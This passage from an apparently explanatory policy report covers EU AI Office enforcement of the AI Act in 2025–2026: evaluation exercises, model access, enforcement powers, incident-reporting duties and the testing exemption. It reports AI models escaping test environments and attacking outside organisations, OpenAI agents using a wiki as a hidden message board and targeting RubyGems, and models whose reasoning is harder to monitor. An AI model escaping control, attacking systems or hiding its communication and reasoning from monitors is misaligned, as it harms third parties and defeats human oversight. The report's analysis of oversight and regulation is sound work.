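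**Faults in the test.** In one puzzle, the agent was told to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failures on InterCode and 13% of Model E's. Many of those attempts might have failed anyway, but if all had succeeded, F's score would have risen to about 74% and E's to about 72%, reversing their order.

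These results matter for the Code because it asks companies to define risk tiers by what their models can do. A company could honestly report that its model had failed a hacking test when the cause was a tight budget or a misnamed file. To find the cause, the Office's staff would have to read records of the attempts, as the testers did here. Exercises like this one are good practice for that work, though two open models on public puzzles are much easier to test than a company's newest model.

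### A new name and a first guide

By the summer of 2025 the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, so the Network's name no longer fitted. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and the UK's new role as coordinator.

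The members agreed in San Diego that evaluators should say what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and check the results for faults. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the members had not settled, including how much to publish about dangerous capabilities. This question directly affects the AI Office because it wants to keep some of its tests private.

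The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first best-practice guide. The guide, written for independent evaluators, covers many of the problems that came up in the third exercise, such as choosing settings, getting a model's best performance and finding bugs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three related papers, by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes, but none by the AI Office. The French paper offers advice that would suit the AI Office. It recommends that evaluators with few resources first settle which decision a test will inform, and start with light tests before going deeper.

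### Waiting for Mythos

In the Network's cybersecurity tests, the Office worked with models that anyone could download. But European officials needed Anthropic's permission to examine the first of its Mythos models, which are exceptionally good at finding security flaws, because the company introduced it in April 2026 and judged it too dangerous for public release.

Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than to the AI Office. ENISA supports DG CONNECT and was a reasonable choice for a model whose main danger was hacking, but a cybersecurity agency is less suited to judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. In her answer to Piotr Müller about the EU's technical capacity, Virkkunen also pointed to ENISA's help and to the powers the Office would gain in August. Pisonero Hernández reports her saying that from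 then on "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory".

ENISA had to wait until September for the next version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had promised the agency access three months earlier, at about the time selected partners received the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, as The New Indian Express reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

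BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents this access as an application of Article 55 of the AI Act. That is doubtful, because Article 55 sets out providers' duties, while Article 92 gives the Commission the power to evaluate models. The spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which sounds more like a negotiated arrangement than a legal demand, even though the Office's new powers had applied since August.

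The US government, as well as Anthropic, could decide when Europeans got the model. BDM reports that in June the government made the company suspend foreign users' access to Mythos 5 and later lifted the restriction. The AI Act can require a provider to give the Office access to its model, but it cannot stop the US government from forbidding that access.

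## Supervising AI companies since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate them, order changes and impose fines. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions but had not announced any formal model evaluation, order or fine.

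### From a question to a fine

Four articles of the AI Act contain the main powers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists them from the mildest to the most severe:

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Whenever it needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | If the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
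| 93 | Require the provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If necessary; an order to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation first |
| 101 | Fine the provider | If the provider breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores an order |

Most cases will start with a request for information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, even if the company has followed every other rule.

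If the answers do not settle the matter, the Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. The provider has to give them access, which can include the source code. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so the Office would struggle to justify such an order if it could not test the model well. Before the Commission orders anything, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

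The most severe orders restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it from people who already use it. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can recall it by switching off access. A recall would be much less effective for a model that anyone can download, because the provider cannot delete other people's copies.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. At a turnover of €200 million, it is 7.5%. The Commission must keep each fine proportionate and take into account commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's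 Court of Justice.

These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office opened three channels for outside information when enforcement began. One, according to the European Commission, is a complaint tool that any person or organisation can use to report the provider of an AI system under the Office's supervision, such as a chatbot from a company that also makes the underlying model. Another lets downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model, complain if they think the model's provider has broken the rules.

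People who work with a provider can use the whistleblower tool to report possible violations securely. The Office promises to keep all these reports confidential, and the Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. It is less clear how much those protections would help an employee in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

The whistleblower tool is probably the most important of the three for systemic risk. Customers can see that a chatbot gives bad answers, but usually only staff know that a model escaped its test environment or that a company cut an evaluation short.

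### The summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had privately informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public. The European Parliament apparently did not know about them beforehand. Brando Benifei, its lead member on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

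Two more OpenAI cases became public in September. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a German-language wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry.

### Did the companies report in time?

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, sets deadlines in days. They run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

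| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

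**Hugging Face and the Anthropic incidents.** Both cases look like serious cybersecurity breaches, so the five-day deadline would apply. The companies told the Commission before they told the public. However, the dates when they discovered and reported the breaches do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether they met the deadline.

Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. In The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says, "We have indeed received an incident report." Ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported it. Regnier's statement is better evidence because he spoke for the body that receives the reports, but he would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about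 the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it. If they waited that long to tell the Office, they probably missed the five-day deadline and perhaps the 15-day one, assuming the misuse of a wiki counts as a serious incident.

**RubyGems** is the clearest case of a possible breach. OpenAI knew of the allegations by 11 September, so a five-day deadline would have ended by 16 September. On 18 September a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report, although it was in contact with the Office. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If so, there may have been nothing serious to report.

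The Act leaves room for this kind of disagreement. Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to health, property or the environment, but unlike the Code's, it does not name cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly, since the incident at Hugging Face was its most serious known one.

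OpenAI has also said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS. That is true of minor misbehaviour in training or testing, but OpenAI had already agreed to the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents. In mid-September it announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

Regnier seemed unhappy with the quality of the reports as well. He said that they were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

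### What the Office has asked

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In the requests, the Office assumed that companies had used that time to prepare their documents and, if they had not signed the Code, to find another way of complying.

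The requests dealt with two subjects. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the way a model is used after release. The Code covers all of these matters, so a company that follows it should have had most of the answers ready.

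More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Virkkunen, they had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or not replied to informal questions about copyright. MLex, citing a Commission spokesman, gives the same number for the requests on safety and copyright together. Euractiv, which is more precise about who received which questions, suggests that far fewer than 30 companies had to answer the ones about safety.

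OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received any of the August requests. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but she said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Regnier said the letters had gone mainly to companies outside those informal talks, and he described both OpenAI and Anthropic as in close contact with the Commission. The two companies with the most serious known incidents may therefore have faced fewer formal questions than others.

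That changed in October, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the breaches and on any European organisations affected, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, called the requests an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

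Virkkunen spoke about the requests at an AI summit in Dublin that month. She said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, and that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Members of the Scientific Panel had warned her at a meeting the week before the Euronews article appeared that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

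The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The first question suggests that the Office still did not have a full list of incidents.

It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works. This becomes less useful if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, or can control what the written version reveals. Less reliable monitoring would also weaken a company's claim that it has had no further escapes since the summer's incidents, because it could miss them.

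On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The cases had therefore not gone beyond Article 91. ENISA tested the two companies' models, apparently by agreement and not under Article 92.

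### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies could argue that the Act did not apply when the incidents happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the Act's drafters never considered agents that escape during testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

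An anonymous Commission official made a narrower argument than Scannell's criticism might suggest, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It points to Hugging Face, which operates worldwide and had EU customers whom the incident affected.

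The text of the Act gives Scannell the better case on unreleased models. The exemption depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, not on whether the model has accidental effects there. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this does little to help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Breaking into another company's computers was almost certainly not the intended purpose.

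The Commission has a stronger case if the model was already on sale. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident was GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Next Web called the company's flagship. If Sol was on the EU market by then, OpenAI already had a duty to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and it could not easily avoid that duty by saying it was running another test. The other model was more capable and unreleased, so the Act could cover only part of the incident.

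Bloomberg's sources described another possible approach, which is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under the anonymous official's argument, the Office would have to wait for a model to escape and cause harm in the EU, whereas a duty to assess risks during research could let the Office question a company's precautions beforehand. That would be more useful for preventing incidents but harder to reconcile with the exemption.

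A similar problem arises with models that a company uses only internally, for example to write its own software. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, says that the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Each side can cite one of these sentences, though recitals only help courts interpret a law and do not bind them.

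The dispute matters less for companies that have signed the Code, because the Code asks them to assess risks throughout a model's development. But the Code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers. If the Court of Justice agreed with Scannell, the Office would have to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily until they released a model, however dangerous it was.

### How firmly to enforce

A few days before the powers took effect, a Commission official told Soares that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and civil society groups had already written to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asking the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties.

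SaferAI, a nonprofit that signed the letter and works for the Office as a contractor, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Chloé Touzet, its policy lead, wanted the Office to concentrate its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because nothing visible had gone wrong yet.

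The Commission's approach has had some results. Both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before the public knew, and dialogue lets a small team learn, with few resources, about models it cannot yet test. Frequent fines could also make companies less candid. The RubyGems incident is the best evidence against this approach, because outside researchers revealed it four months after it happened, even though OpenAI was in regular contact with the Office.

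Regnier took a harder line as the incidents accumulated. On 11 September he told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission has not yet ordered a restriction or recall, and it would need to establish the facts before it could defend such an order in court.

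In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to follow the requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies say about their computing power and test results, since the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

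This second request is more practical for now. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer only if it discovers that the answer is misleading, so asking more questions will not help much unless the Office can check the replies independently.

The US administration objects to Europe's digital rules more generally. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that the new powers would add to the tension between the Commission and American AI companies.

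The objection has some basis, since most of the leading developers are American and would pay most of any large fines. Companies also have reason to complain about uncertainty, because lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers testing and the law does not say clearly which incidents companies must report. But the first requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and the questions about safety followed incidents that the companies had disclosed. American regulators were asking about those incidents too. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, the day the Euronews article appeared.
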